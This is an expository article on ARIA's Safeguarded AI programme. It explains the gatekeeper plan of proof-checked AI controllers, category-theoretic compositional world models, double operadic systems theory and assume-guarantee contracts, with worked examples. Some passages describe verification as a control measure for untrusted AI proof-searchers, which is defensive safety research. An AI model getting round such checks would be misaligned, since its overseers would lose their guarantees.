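# Category theory for compositional world models in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

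## Why did a programme for safe AI turn to category theory?

Safeguarded AI is a £59m research programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. It started in 2024 and runs until the end of 2027. Its original aim was to let AI systems operate things like power grids and supply chains with mathematical guarantees of safety. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, designed the programme and was its first director.

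Technical Area 1.1 (TA1.1), the programme's theory strand, defines the languages in which people and AI systems write models of the world, safety requirements and proofs. Its founders bet that category theory, a branch of pure mathematics from the 1940s about how things relate and combine, could supply a single language for building large models from smaller ones and writing proofs about them. Few of the scientists and engineers who build such models use category theory.

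### A proof before deployment

Developers mostly judge the safety of an AI model by testing it. In *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need*, Dalrymple (2023) doubted that testing would be enough for systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience, and proposed mathematical proof as a neglected alternative. By that paper's count, fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods. Dalrymple (2024) made the objection to testing more specific in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis. Testers can put a finite list of prompts to a model, or ask skilled users to try to make it fail, but they learn little if they find no fault, because the public will use the model in ways that nobody tried.

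The 2024 plan replaced the test with a proof, in an arrangement Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. Frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of the day, would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a safety requirement. Other copies would search for a proof that a particular AI controller meets the requirement within that model, and a training process would adjust the controller until such a proof was possible. A small program would then check the proof, and operators would deploy the controller only if the proof passed.

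One example, already used in *Towards a Research Program on Compositional World-Modeling* (davidad and Lynch, 2023), is a neural network that helps to run a power grid. This controller reads voltages and currents, and decides when to switch power stations on or off and when to charge or discharge large batteries. The *world model* is a mathematical description of the possible states of the grid and its surroundings (voltages, battery charge, weather, demand) and of how they change. It takes the controller's decisions as an input.

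The *specification* is a formal statement of which behaviours are acceptable. In the founding thesis, Dalrymple gave an example that compares two runs of the world model with the same random events, one with the AI controller in the slot and one with a controller that does nothing. The probability that somebody comes to harm in the first run but not in the second must be below one in ten thousand. Checking this requires a detailed world model, which has to include people and the ways in which a power cut can hurt them.

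The *certificate* is evidence that the system meets the specification, in a form that a simple program can check. Finding it may be very hard. Checking it should be easy, in the way that multiplication checks a factorisation. Dalrymple wanted certificates for statements of this general form:

$$\forall \theta \in \Theta,\quad P\Big(B\big(x(t_1(\theta)),\theta\big)\;\Big|\;A\big(x(t_0(\theta)),\theta\big)\Big)\in\big[\,l(\theta),\,u(\theta)\,\big]$$

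Here x(t) is the state of the system at time t. If condition A holds at the earlier time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at the later time t₁ lies between l and u. θ stands for circumstances that may vary, and the statement must hold for all of them. On the grid, θ could be the transmission line that fails. A could be the condition that the batteries are at least half full at that moment, and B that some district has no power ten minutes later. With l = 0 and u = 10⁻⁴, the proof must show that if A holds, the probability of B is at most 10⁻⁴ for every line, not just on average.

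Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the modellers forget that heat makes power lines sag, the grid can fail even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple therefore wanted teams of people to audit the models. This means human experts must be able to read the modelling language, but it must also be exact enough for proofs, and these two demands are in tension.

### Categories and composition

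A category consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for composing arrows. *Compositional System Dynamics* (Li, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition. If one arrow runs from c to d and another from d to e, there is a composite arrow from c to e. Every object has an identity arrow, and composing it with another arrow leaves that arrow unchanged. When three arrows follow one another, the result is the same whether the first two or the last two are composed first.

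In a railway, for example, the objects are stations and the arrows are journeys. You compose two journeys by changing trains where the first one ends, and each station's identity arrow is the journey of staying there.

The railway also shows what "compositional" means. A method is compositional if it derives facts about a whole from facts about its parts and the way they are connected. For example, the length of a journey with one change is the sum of the lengths of its two legs. Delays are harder to combine, because a five-minute delay on the first leg may not affect the traveller's arrival time, or may make them an hour late if they miss the connection. Someone who knows only the average delay of each train cannot work out the average delay of the trip. They would need more detail about each leg, such as how late the first train can run and how long the second one waits.

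The rule that turns journeys into distances is an example of a functor, a translation from one category to another that respects composition. (Numbers under addition also form a category, with a single object.) Modellers care about functors that translate diagrams into behaviour. With such a functor, joining two diagrams and then working out the behaviour gives the same answer as working out each diagram's behaviour and then joining the results.

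### The argument for the bet

Describing a real system takes several kinds of mathematics. On a power grid, differential equations describe the currents. A modeller may describe random breakdowns with a Markov process, in which the chances of the next state depend only on the present one. A Petri net, a diagram of resources that events use up and produce, suits a repair job that cannot start without a crew, a van and a spare transformer. The controller is a neural network. Systems from different fields also affect each other. In one of Dalrymple's examples, a lockdown during an epidemic changes the demand for electricity.

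The programme did not choose one of these languages in advance because that would limit what anyone could model, as its present director, Nora Ammann, explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. Dalrymple had drawn on an essay by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, who argued that people should build into machines only general methods for finding pictures of the world, not their own pictures. TA1.1 would therefore look for a *meta-ontology*, a framework in which people can write many ontologies and join them, rather than write an ontology itself. An ontology is a list of the kinds of thing in the world and their possible relationships. Ordinary differential equations are already a limited meta-ontology, since they can describe planets and populations equally well.

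davidad and Lynch expected to need several definitions of a system, with formal translations between them. Smooth systems obey theorems that fail for systems that jump. A modeller should be able to use those theorems while working on a smooth component, then translate it into a broader class of systems to connect it to a random component.

Ammann argues that what the languages share is diagrams. Circuits, Petri nets and the syntax trees of computer programs all consist of objects in relations that follow definite rules, and category theory is a general theory of such things. The bet on category theory depends on this argument, which is weaker than it sounds. Two notations can both use boxes and lines and still describe behaviours that do not fit together. For each language, someone has to find the functor from diagrams to behaviour and prove that it respects the way diagrams are joined.

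Formal models and proofs are also slow to produce, which is a large part of why most engineers do without them. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024), on a workshop in Birmingham that March, tied the hopes for category theory to the growing ability of AI models to write code and prove theorems. People would define the question exactly, and AI would do much of the work of answering it. The alternative Dalrymple and Lynch had in mind was a scientific model that exists only as 100,000 lines of loosely specified Python, so nobody can be confident about how it will behave on inputs it has never run. Certificates make it acceptable to use an untrusted AI system to search for proofs, because a bad proof fails the check whoever wrote it. Later AI progress supported this part of the argument. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier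 model of the past year had exceeded his expectations.

### Codd's tables, and what Modelica lacks

ARIA often compares the project with the history of databases. In 1970 the computer scientist Edgar Codd proposed the relational model, which represents all data as tables, or "relations" in mathematics, and gives users a small set of operations that combine tables into further tables. Users can build long queries out of short ones because each query returns another table, and they don't need to know how the machine stores the data. The query language SQL is based on this model. TA1.1 would provide similar operations for uncertain knowledge, which would combine world models into further world models. Ammann still used the comparison in 2026 and added that the heaviest users would now be AI agents.

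This makes the ambition clear enough but gives little reason to think it can be achieved. Codd had to handle one kind of object, the table, whereas TA1.1 has to accommodate every kind of model listed above and more.

Engineers can also already join models in Modelica, a language that describes physical systems by equations and supports standard units and sudden events. They have used it for nuclear power plants and combustion engines, according to the talk notes *what modelica is and why we still need languages like it*, though it does not handle quantities that vary continuously through space. ARIA found both Modelica and DTDL, a language for "digital twins" (software replicas of real equipment), inadequate because, in its judgement, neither can express probabilistic models of real-world systems or keep track of successive versions of them, let alone hold proofs that a neural controller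 meets a probabilistic specification. These objections did not concern composition itself or Modelica's spatial limitation.

### What the 2024 call asked for

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (April 2024) turned these hopes into a list of requirements. The grid examples here are illustrations.

- World models should combine three kinds of uncertainty. One is probability, such as the chance of a windless evening. Another is nondeterminism, where nobody can give a probability, as with the next move of a saboteur. The third is partiality, where a process may fail to return any answer. For the first two together, ARIA suggested credal sets, which replace a single probability distribution with a whole set of them, including all their mixtures.
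- Modellers should be able to join models in three ways. A system may switch between alternative modes, like a grid that goes from normal running into an emergency. Systems may exist side by side and have to agree at a shared interface, as two regional grids agree on the voltage where they meet. Or the behaviour of one system may set the parameters of another, as the weather does for a wind farm.
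- The language should let people state and check how two models are related: that one exactly simulates the other, that one is a sound simplification of the other, or that the two differ by no more than a known amount. A sound simplification allows everything that the detailed model can do, so a proof that the simple model never reaches a dangerous state covers the detailed one as well.
- A change to a component should need only a small change to the model of the whole system and to the proof. An operator who replaces one battery should not have to prove the safety of the entire grid again.

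ARIA also wanted a language that could represent a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, and check at least two kinds of certificate. It cared more about keeping descriptions short than about reducing computation, which makes sense if people must read the descriptions and machines will do the remaining work.

Of these items, the one about small changes makes composition hard to avoid. A proof that treats the grid as a single block must be redone after every repair. Most of a proof can be reused only if it is divided into the same parts as the grid.

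ARIA preferred category theory but did not require it. In the call, it welcomed several categorical approaches by name and was open to others. It was firmer about probability and causation, and was unlikely to want any approach that was hard to reconcile with either.

### The cost of starting again

Sceptics point to the work required before category theory brings any benefit. *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?*, Wolchover's March 2026 essay for Quanta Magazine, examined how applied category theory was faring outside mathematics. The mathematicians she interviewed admitted that they had no foothold in climate modelling, though it ought to suit the theory because climate models combine the work of many specialists. Those models already work well enough, even though the way they are patched together lacks rigour. "It's a big investment before you can reap the benefits,"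 said Amar Hadzihasanovic, a mathematician at Tallinn University of Technology who also works in Safeguarded AI. He told her that when modellers hear that their model would be better if they rebuilt it from first principles, they usually ask how long that will take.

Epidemiology is a fairer test because the software already exists. Epidemiologists often draw stock and flow diagrams, in which boxes stand for groups of people (susceptible, infected, recovered) and arrows for the rates at which people move between them. *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams* (Baez, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes two faults in the existing programs. The programs offered no proper way to join two models, so users copied both into a third by hand. They also treated every diagram as a set of differential equations, although the same diagram could describe random events that happen to individuals.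 The team's own package, StockFlow, joins diagrams at shared stocks and keeps the diagram separate from its interpretation. The team used it to rebuild a simplified version of a COVID-19 model used in Canada.

Wolchover reported that StockFlow had still not spread among epidemiologists four years later. Baez and colleagues had already written in 2022 that getting intended users to adopt such software was one of the main challenges of their field.

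The practitioners reply that the informal way also causes problems, but later. Li and colleagues concede that modellers can connect models by hand in ordinary software. But then it is unclear how the structure and behaviour of the combined model relate to those of its parts, and the software cannot do much to keep the connections consistent. With a formal account, a team could assemble a model from parts that others have already tested and checked for units. John Baez told Wolchover that a conventional program containing the number 35 has no record of whether it means dollars, people or doses. Nathaniel Osgood, an epidemiological modeller who worked on Canada's pandemic response, now teaches StockFlow to his students. As for the difficulty of the mathematics, *AlgebraicSystems* (2022) proposes verification software based on category theory that people could use without knowing any. It would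 simply warn them when two parts do not fit.

The objection is weaker for Safeguarded AI than for climate science, though it still applies. A climate scientist who already has a working model gains only some rigour by rebuilding it. Someone who needs a certificate has no working alternative, because a patched-together simulation does not come with a proof. AI has also made the rebuilding much easier, but it makes other approaches easier too, including building ad hoc connections between models and proving results about one particular system without a general theory.

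### How much of this needs category theory?

Mixed systems, the danger of fixing one language, the need to update proofs piece by piece and the supply of AI labour are all reasons for compositional modelling, but none of them requires category theory. Modelica, for example, is compositional but isn't based on category theory. The Topos Institute spends much of its time applying category theory, yet its blog post *Declarative Models and Collaborative Modeling* (2024) calls the philosophy behind the work it describes "not explicitly category-theoretic".

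The boldest claim for category theory comes from davidad and Lynch, who called it the only intellectual tradition mature and broad enough for the task. They did not compare it with any alternative. They also acknowledged that the framework might not improve how particular systems are solved, and saw its value in organising the field so that rigorous analysis by computer becomes easier.

StockFlow illustrates a better reason. Suppose one diagram has separate boxes for people who have recovered and people who have died, and a simpler diagram has a single box for both. Baez and colleagues state that the second correctly simplifies the first exactly when the rate of the merged flow equals the rate of recovery plus the rate of death. Such a simplification is a map of systems, a structure-preserving comparison between two models. When the diagrams are parts of a larger model, simplifying the parts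 and then joining them should give the same model as joining them first and simplifying afterwards. The 2022 version of StockFlow could join open diagrams but did not support maps between them. Baez and colleagues pointed to double categories, which handle both, and TA1.1's central framework, the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), takes the same approach.

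## How does a double category describe a system built from parts?

A double category has two kinds of arrow, while an ordinary category has one. In the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS), one kind connects systems and the other compares them. Libkind and Myers (2025) set out this framework, with ARIA funding, in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*. They leave the meaning of "system" open and describe what any definition must supply.

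### Operads and process theories

Mathematicians already had two ways to describe how systems combine. One uses an operad, a collection of operations that each take several inputs and give one output. Here the operations are wiring diagrams, which show how to connect the interfaces of several systems to form one system. Like a circuit board with empty sockets, a wiring diagram doesn't specify which systems fill it. An *algebra* for the operad gives the set of systems that fit each interface and a rule for combining them according to each diagram.

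The other approach, a process theory, treats each system as an arrow from an input interface to an output interface. Modellers join systems end to end by composing arrows, and can also set them side by side. This suits a production line better than a resistor, which has two ends, neither of which is the input. The wiring is also only the order in which someone composed the arrows, not a separate object.

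Neither approach includes maps of systems. Libkind and Myers count many things as maps: a simplification that merges two populations, a proof that one system simulates another, a steady state, and a trajectory. They also count Lyapunov functions, which never increase as a system runs and so can show that it is stable. Corfield (2025), in *Safeguarding via category-theoretic systems theory*, compares maps to survey work. A map into a population picks out a sample, and a map out of it sorts people, for instance by age. Similarly, maps into a system pick out its trajectories, and maps out of it sort its states.

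Earlier researchers had added maps to both approaches, but at first only between systems with the same interface, which excluded most of the useful maps. For example, a trajectory of a water tank is a map between a clock and the tank, which have different interfaces because the clock shows the time and the tank shows its level. Kenny Courser removed the restriction in his 2020 thesis by using double categories.

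### Two kinds of arrow and a square

A double category consists of objects, tight arrows between them, loose arrows between them, and squares. A square has tight arrows for its vertical sides and loose arrows for its top and bottom:

$$\begin{array}{ccc} X & \xrightarrow{\;R\;} & Y\\ {\scriptstyle f}\downarrow & & \downarrow{\scriptstyle g}\\ X' & \xrightarrow{\;S\;} & Y' \end{array}$$

In one of Corfield's examples, the objects are sets, the tight arrows are functions and the loose arrows are relations. Suppose X is the set of a firm's employees, Y is the set of its projects, and R relates employees to the projects they work on. The function f sends employees to their departments, g sends projects to their clients, and S relates departments to the clients they serve. There is a square exactly when, for every project an employee works on, the employee's department serves that project's client.

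Squares can be pasted side by side or one above the other. In a block of four, pasting the rows first gives the same result as pasting the columns first. Tight arrows obey the composition laws of an ordinary category exactly, while loose arrows obey them only up to isomorphism, that is, up to a reversible relabelling.

In *Double Categories of Open Systems*, Baez (2025) uses electrical circuits to explain why this leeway is needed. An open circuit is a graph of resistors with two sets of terminals, each mapped to nodes of the graph. This arrangement is called a cospan, with the circuit as its apex and the two sets of terminals as its feet. To compose two cospans, you glue the circuits together at the terminals they share, an operation called a pushout. If you glue three circuits together, the order may affect the names of the nodes but not the circuit itself. A double category keeps the actual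 circuits and accepts this leeway, because if you treated all circuits that differ only in their names as one, you could no longer point to a particular node.

In Baez and Courser's approach, interfaces are the objects, open systems are the loose arrows and maps between systems are the squares. Libkind and Myers kept the squares but objected that the approach hides the wiring and assumes that each interface divides into input and output. The second objection hardly applies to cospans, because Baez treats left and right as purely a convention. The hidden wiring is a more serious problem. In one published example of open Petri nets, a single place has two labels because it has to join two different places in the neighbouring net, so the modeller had to know the neighbouring net before designing the interface. Baez acknowledges that operads allow more general patterns of composition.

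### A module of systems

Libkind and Myers therefore separate the systems from their connections. Their double category contains only what happens between systems:

- The objects are interfaces.
- The tight arrows are maps of interfaces, for example one that merges two dials into one.
- The loose arrows are interactions, such as wiring diagrams.
- The squares show when maps of interfaces are compatible with interactions.

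The systems form a *module* over this double category. You can apply an interaction to a system and get another system, much as you can multiply a vector by a number and get another vector. A module of systems consists of systems and maps between them, an interface for each system, and a rule for applying interactions to both systems and maps. Modellers can also place systems side by side without letting them interact, so one interaction can connect any number of parts.

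Myers organised systems over double categories in 2021, but *Twisted double functors and loosely discrete opfibrations* (Lambert, Myers and Patterson, 2026) points out that his examples assumed that loose arrows composed exactly. The 2025 version corrected this.

### Two coupled stores

For example, two stores hold nonnegative amounts x and y. At each step, a store loses half its content and receives an inflow, a for the x-store and b for the y-store.

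Each store is a Moore machine: a system with a state, an output that depends only on the state, and a rule that updates the state from each input. The x-store shows its level, so its readout and update are

$$r(x)=x,\qquad u(a,x)=\tfrac{x}{2}+a.$$

The y-store has the same form, with b in place of a. A pair of functions like this is called a lens. One function maps the state to an observable output, and the other uses an input to change the state.

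The wiring is a lens as well. Its outward function f turns the outputs of the parts into the output of the whole, and its inward function f♯ works out the input of each part from those outputs and any input from outside. Here the whole shows both levels and has no outside input, and each store receives k times the other's level:

$$f(x,y)=(x,y),\qquad f^\sharp(x,y)=(ky,\;kx).$$

To compose the machines with the wiring, first read the outputs, then use f♯ to turn them into inputs, then update. This means substituting a = ky and b = kx:

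$$(x,y)\;\longmapsto\;\Big(\tfrac{x}{2}+ky,\;\; \tfrac{y}{2}+kx\Big).$$

The result is again a Moore machine, so it can become a part of something larger.

With k = 0.5, whatever leaves one store enters the other. Starting from (8, 4), the x-store keeps 4 and receives 2, while the y-store keeps 2 and receives 4, which gives (6, 6). At the next step each store keeps 3 and receives 3, so (6, 6) is a steady state.

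A plain wiring diagram for Moore machines can only pass on, copy or drop values, so multiplying by k requires a small box on each wire. Libkind and Myers allow such boxes.

### Splitting a store

Now suppose that a more detailed model divides the x-store into two halves, x₁ and x₂, which share the inflow equally:

$$x_1'=\tfrac{x_1}{2}+\tfrac{a}{2},\qquad x_2'=\tfrac{x_2}{2}+\tfrac{a}{2}.$$

The split store shows both levels, so its interface differs from that of the single store. The candidate for a simplifying map is x = x₁ + x₂, on the states and on the outputs, with the inflow a left alone. A map of Moore machines has to pass two tests. The outputs must match, which they do, since both sides give x₁ + x₂. And updating before simplifying must give the same result as simplifying before updating:

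$$x_1'+x_2'=\tfrac{x_1+x_2}{2}+a=\tfrac{x}{2}+a=x'.$$

So the single store is an exact simplification of the split one. Whether it stays exact inside a larger system depends on the wiring. If the wiring of the detailed model sends k(x₁ + x₂) to the y-store, the two wirings always deliver the same inflows, and there is a square between them. Pasting the map of the stores onto this square gives a map between the two composite systems, without examining the composites. For example, the detailed model moves from halves of 5 and 3 and y = 4 to halves of 3.5 and 2.5 and y = 6. The new halves add up to 6, as in the simple model.

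Now let the y-store receive its inflow from the first half only, so that b = kx₁. Halves of (8, 0) and (0, 8) both simplify to x = 8, but the first pair sends 4 to the y-store and the second sends nothing. No rule based on x alone can reproduce this, so there is no square. The simplification therefore fails in this system, although it was correct for the store on its own.

The second kind of arrow lets a double category express the map between the two composites and the condition on the wiring that makes the map possible. An operad algebra can build both composites, but it can't express the map or the condition.

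### Three families of systems

Libkind and Myers give general recipes, called doctrines, for building a module from simpler mathematical data. Without them, one would have to prove all the laws of a module again for every kind of system, which would be slow.

The *port-plugging* doctrine covers diagrams that can be glued together. An open Petri net for infection has one event, which turns a susceptible and an infected person into two infected people. Another net has an event that turns an infected person into a recovered one. Each net exposes its two populations as ports, and a wiring diagram that identifies the two "infected" ports produces the standard SIR model of an epidemic (susceptible, infected, recovered). Merging the recovered population with the susceptible one then gives a map to the SIS model. This simplification is sound but, unlike the one for the stores, not exact, because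 the SIS model also allows reinfection.

Baez's structured cospans, whose interfaces have less structure than the systems they belong to, also fit into this doctrine. Libkind and Myers show how to repackage them as a module in which the interface is fixed in advance and the interaction does the gluing. The two approaches organise the same systems differently, so a modeller who has built open Petri nets as cospans can keep using them.

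In the *variable-sharing* doctrine, a system is a space of possible behaviours with some variables exposed. When two systems share a variable, the behaviours of the combined system are the pairs that agree on that variable. The engineer Jan Willems described control systems this way, and classical mechanics fits too. Neither system is treated as the cause of the other's behaviour, which agrees with a principle Baez cites from physics that if one system can affect another, the second can also affect the first. The distinction between input and output is more natural in engineering.

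The doctrine of *generalised Moore machines* covers systems that have inputs and outputs and are connected by lenses. To use it, you choose a kind of state space and define what counts as a possible change from each state. For the stores, a change is the next state. For a differential equation it is a velocity, for a Markov decision process a probability distribution over next states, and for a nondeterministic machine a set of next states.

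The recipes also translate between kinds of system. Euler's method, for example, replaces a differential equation with discrete steps. The equation dx/dt = a − x/2 becomes the x-store if each step lasts one unit of time. Wiring two such equations together and then applying Euler's method gives the same machine as applying the method to each and then wiring the results together. The steps may still be inaccurate, but the wiring introduces no further discrepancy.

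### Trajectories and clocks

In DOTS, a trajectory is a map from a clock. The simplest clock is a Moore machine whose state is a whole number n. It shows n and moves to n + 1 at each tick. A map from this clock to the x-store gives a level xₙ and an inflow aₙ for every n, and the test for a map requires that xₙ₊₁ = xₙ/2 + aₙ, which is the condition for the levels to be a trajectory.

Composing a trajectory of the split store with the map x = x₁ + x₂ gives a trajectory of the single store. Trajectories of parts also combine. For example, the x-store could have levels 8, 6, 6, … and inflows 2, 3, 3, …, while the y-store has levels 4, 6, 6, … and inflows 4, 3, 3, …. Each inflow is half the other store's level, as the wiring requires, so together they form a trajectory of the pair. Myers had proved a general theorem of this kind for any system that serves as a clock, so modellers don't need a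 new proof for each kind of machine.

According to LocalCharts' *Systems Theory and Systems Practice Discussions* (2024), notes from a March 2024 meeting in Oxford, nobody had known how to extend the idea to Markov chains, whose next state is random, though a group at the meeting sketched an answer. The counting clock fails because its next state is certain, so a map out of it can follow a random machine only along steps that are also certain.

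*Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory* (Wang, 2025) requires trajectories to contain the joint distribution of the states at different times, because separate probabilities for each moment are not enough. Suppose the chance of a blackout is 10% at noon and 10% at one o'clock. The chance of at least one blackout could be anything from 10% to 20%, depending on how the two are related, and whether the system meets a safety requirement may depend on the difference. Wang also added a third kind of arrow, for restricting a trajectory to part of its time span. Combining the trajectories of two parts requires the assumption that they are independent once their behaviour at the shared interface is known. A storm that damages two power stations at once would break this assumption unless the model represents the storm at the interface.

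*Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories* (Lynch, Myers and colleagues, 2026) keeps two kinds of arrow by changing the clock. In the simplest version, the clock's state is a list of random results, and each tick adds another. Suppose a faulty store keeps half its content if a coin lands heads and loses everything if it lands tails. If the store starts at 8, a map from the clock sends the empty list to 8, "heads" to 4, "tails" to 0 and "heads, heads" to 2. Each list fixes the whole history, so the map also determines the joint distribution. For a more general version of this clock, Lynch and colleagues proved that the maps correspond exactly to the trajectories that probability theorists already use. The proof requires all randomness to be inside the systems, so a modeller has to represent a noisy cable as a system rather than as wiring.

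They also built a nondeterministic clock, which adds an arbitrary choice to the list instead of a random one. They had no standard definition to match here, and left readers to judge whether the resulting idea of a trajectory is useful. Clocks for random systems in continuous time are still a conjecture. So are clocks for mixtures of probability and nondeterminism, which ARIA had asked for in 2024, because the usual construction of machines fails for sets of probability distributions. Wang's theory can represent such mixtures by naming each choice that has no known probability.

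All these clocks require the parts to keep the same time. The two stores update at the same tick, but computers on a network or controllers in distant substations may not. Chaudhuri (2026) asked about DOTS on a forum for category theorists, in *On composing morphisms of directed wiring diagrams*, and David Corfield replied that modules of systems work well with one global clock. If each part has its own clock, modellers also have to specify how the clocks combine, and for this he recommended algebras for double operads, which are operads with maps between their operations.

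Libkind and Myers worked with modules rather than double operads, despite the name of their theory, because modules made the constructions easier. They put off a formal comparison of the two. In *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, Myers conjectured that they are equivalent under certain conditions. How far that equivalence extends matters for the programme's own example, a power grid, because a grid has many clocks.

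## When does a guarantee about the parts hold for the whole?

Engineers can rarely prove that a component is safe whatever happens around it. A battery, for example, stays cool only if nobody draws too much current from it. Engineers therefore usually rely on an assume-guarantee contract, which is a promise about a component's output that holds as long as its inputs meet stated conditions. The computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed reasoning with such contracts in 1985, and this has become a standard way to check large systems piece by piece. Capucci and Myers (2026) brought the method into DOTS in the ARIA-funded paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*.

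### Contracts for single machines

A certificate for a Moore machine uses three yes-or-no conditions: φ for safe states, α for allowed inputs and γ for guaranteed outputs. With u for the update and r for the readout, the machine must satisfy

$$\varphi(x)\wedge\alpha(a)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(a,x)),\qquad \varphi(x)\Rightarrow\gamma(r(x)).$$

From a safe state, an allowed input leads to a safe state, and every safe state gives a guaranteed output. So a machine that starts in a safe state and receives only allowed inputs stays safe.

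The x-store from the previous section keeps half its content and adds its inflow. Its contract is that the level stays at most 10 if the inflow is at most 5. This holds because the next level is at most 10/2 + 5 = 10. The y-store has the same contract.

Each store's safety at the next step depends on both stores being safe now, so the argument isn't circular even though the stores feed each other. Each store's output depends only on its current state, not on its input. If both levels are within their limits now, both outputs are too. The wiring turns those outputs into inputs, and then the levels change.

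Without this delay, the reasoning can fail. Two devices that pass their input straight to their output each meet the contract "if the input is at most 5, the output is at most 5". If they are connected in a loop, both could carry the value 100 without breaking either contract, because neither input is at most 5.

### Joining certified parts

The wiring needs a certificate as well. Write o for the outputs of all the parts and i for any input from outside. As before, f produces the output of the whole and f♯ produces the inputs of the parts. The wiring must satisfy

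$$\gamma_{\text{parts}}(o)\wedge\alpha_{\text{whole}}(i)\Rightarrow\alpha_{\text{parts}}\big(f^\sharp(o,i)\big),\qquad \gamma_{\text{parts}}(o)\Rightarrow\gamma_{\text{whole}}\big(f(o)\big).$$

If every part meets its guarantee and the outside input is allowed, then every part receives an allowed input and the whole produces its guaranteed output.

Capucci and Myers prove a rule they call COMP: certified parts joined by certified wiring give a certified whole. With W for the wiring, M₁ to Mₙ for the machines, ∥ for placing them side by side and ⊨ for "has the certificate", the rule is

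$$\frac{W\models\binom{\alpha_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\alpha_n}{\gamma_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\gamma_n}\leftrightarrows\binom{\alpha}{\gamma}\qquad M_j\models\binom{\varphi_j}{\varphi_j}\leftrightarrows\binom{\alpha_j}{\gamma_j}\ \text{ for every } j}{W\circ(M_1\parallel\cdots\parallel M_n)\models\binom{\varphi_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\varphi_n}{\varphi_1\wedge\cdots\wedge\varphi_n}\leftrightarrows\binom{\alpha}{\gamma}}$$

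The statement below the line follows from those above it.

In the example, each store receives k times the other's level. With k = 0.5, levels of at most 10 give inflows of at most 5, so the wiring passes the check and both stores stay at or below 10. An operator could replace the y-store with quite different equipment, and the rest of the proof would still hold as long as the new equipment met the same contract. In 2024, ARIA asked for components to be replaceable in this way.

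With k = 0.75, both stores still meet their contracts, which don't mention k. But the inflows can now reach 7.5, so the wiring fails the check, and the levels do rise from (10, 10) to (12.5, 12.5). Other limits wouldn't help, because the total grows by a quarter at every step.

None of this arithmetic needs category theory, and computer scientists had already studied such contracts for Moore machines. Capucci and Myers add a general construction. They noticed that a certified Moore machine is itself a Moore machine, built from sets that carry a condition instead of plain sets, so certificates compose because machines compose. Extending contracts to another kind of machine requires a suitable notion of condition and checking a few laws, but not proving COMP again.

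### Who finds the contracts?

If the wiring is uneven, with a = 0.75y and b = 0.25x, the equal contracts fail, since (10, 10) goes to (12.5, 7.5). With limits of 10 for x and 6 for y, and inflows of at most 5 and 3, each store meets its new contract. The wiring delivers at most 0.75 × 6 = 4.5 to the x-store and 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to the y-store. Both are within the inflow limits, so COMP certifies the pair.

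COMP can check contracts only after someone has found them. Finding them is easy in this example. If a = k₁y and b = k₂x, limits X and Y work when k₁Y ≤ X/2 and k₂X ≤ Y/2. Such positive limits exist exactly when k₁k₂ ≤ ¼, which is also exactly when the levels stay bounded. But working this out requires looking at both stores and the wiring together, which the compositional method was supposed to avoid.

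In *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025), Monir, Ait Si and colleagues automate part of the search. They treat the influence of each subsystem's neighbours as a disturbance and calculate the largest disturbance under which the subsystem still meets its specification. They then use these figures to refine the assumptions and guarantees in turn. They prove the procedure correct for two subsystems, extend it to larger networks and try it on a model of a small direct-current grid. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) describes a search for a "bridge formula" that serves as the guarantee of one component and the assumption of another. In the example, the bridge formula is "y is at most 6". Untrusted AI could do the searching, as it could for proofs.

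### From a simple model to a detailed one

The second rule, SUBST, uses maps of systems. Let σ simplify the states of a detailed machine M to those of a simpler machine M′, while g and g♯ translate the outputs and inputs. Then

$$\frac{(\sigma,g,g_\sharp):M\to M'\qquad M'\models\binom{\varphi}{\varphi}\leftrightarrows\binom{\alpha}{\gamma}}{M\models\binom{\varphi\circ\sigma}{\varphi\circ\sigma}\leftrightarrows\binom{\alpha\circ g_\sharp}{\gamma\circ g}}$$

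A certificate for the simple machine thus transfers to the detailed one. We can test whether a detailed state is safe by simplifying it and testing the result.

The split store has two halves, x₁ and x₂. Setting x = x₁ + x₂ simplifies it to the single store, so SUBST gives the split store the contract "x₁ + x₂ is at most 10 if the inflow is at most 5" without a new proof. The contract doesn't limit the halves separately, so halves of 9 and 1 count as safe.

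One wiring in the previous section broke the simplification because the y-store received its inflow from the first half only. With k = 0.5, the safety proof still holds for that wiring. The first half can't exceed the sum, which is at most 10, so the inflow kx₁ is at most 5 and COMP applies. A contract needs only an inequality, which can hold even when no exact map of the whole system exists.

SUBST itself requires an exact map. If one half lost 49% of its content at each step and the other lost 51%, the next total would depend on how the content was divided between the halves, so the rule would not apply. In its 2024 call, ARIA also asked for comparisons between models that differ by a known amount, which this rule doesn't provide.

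### Stability

The contracts so far guarantee that a system stays inside a set of states. A grid operator also wants the voltage to return to normal after a disturbance. For differential equations, the classic certificate of such a return is a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from equilibrium that falls as the system runs. Engineers can check it from the equations without solving them, and Ammann calls it the canonical example of a certificate that is much easier to check than to find.

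A component can't be expected to settle completely while its neighbours keep pushing it. Input-to-state stability, which the mathematician Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, allows for this:

$$|x(t)|\le\kappa_1\big(\kappa_2(|x(0)|)\,e^{-t}\big)+\kappa_3\big(\sup|a|\big)$$

The κs are increasing functions that equal zero at zero. The first term decays over time, and the second depends only on the largest input. The local version applies only to states and inputs near the equilibrium.

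In continuous time, the x-store follows dx/dt = a − x/2. Take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. Then

$$\frac{dV}{dt}=2x\Big(a-\frac{x}{2}\Big)\le 2a^2-\frac{V}{2}.$$

V falls whenever x is greater than 2a, so an inflow of 5 cannot hold the level above 10.

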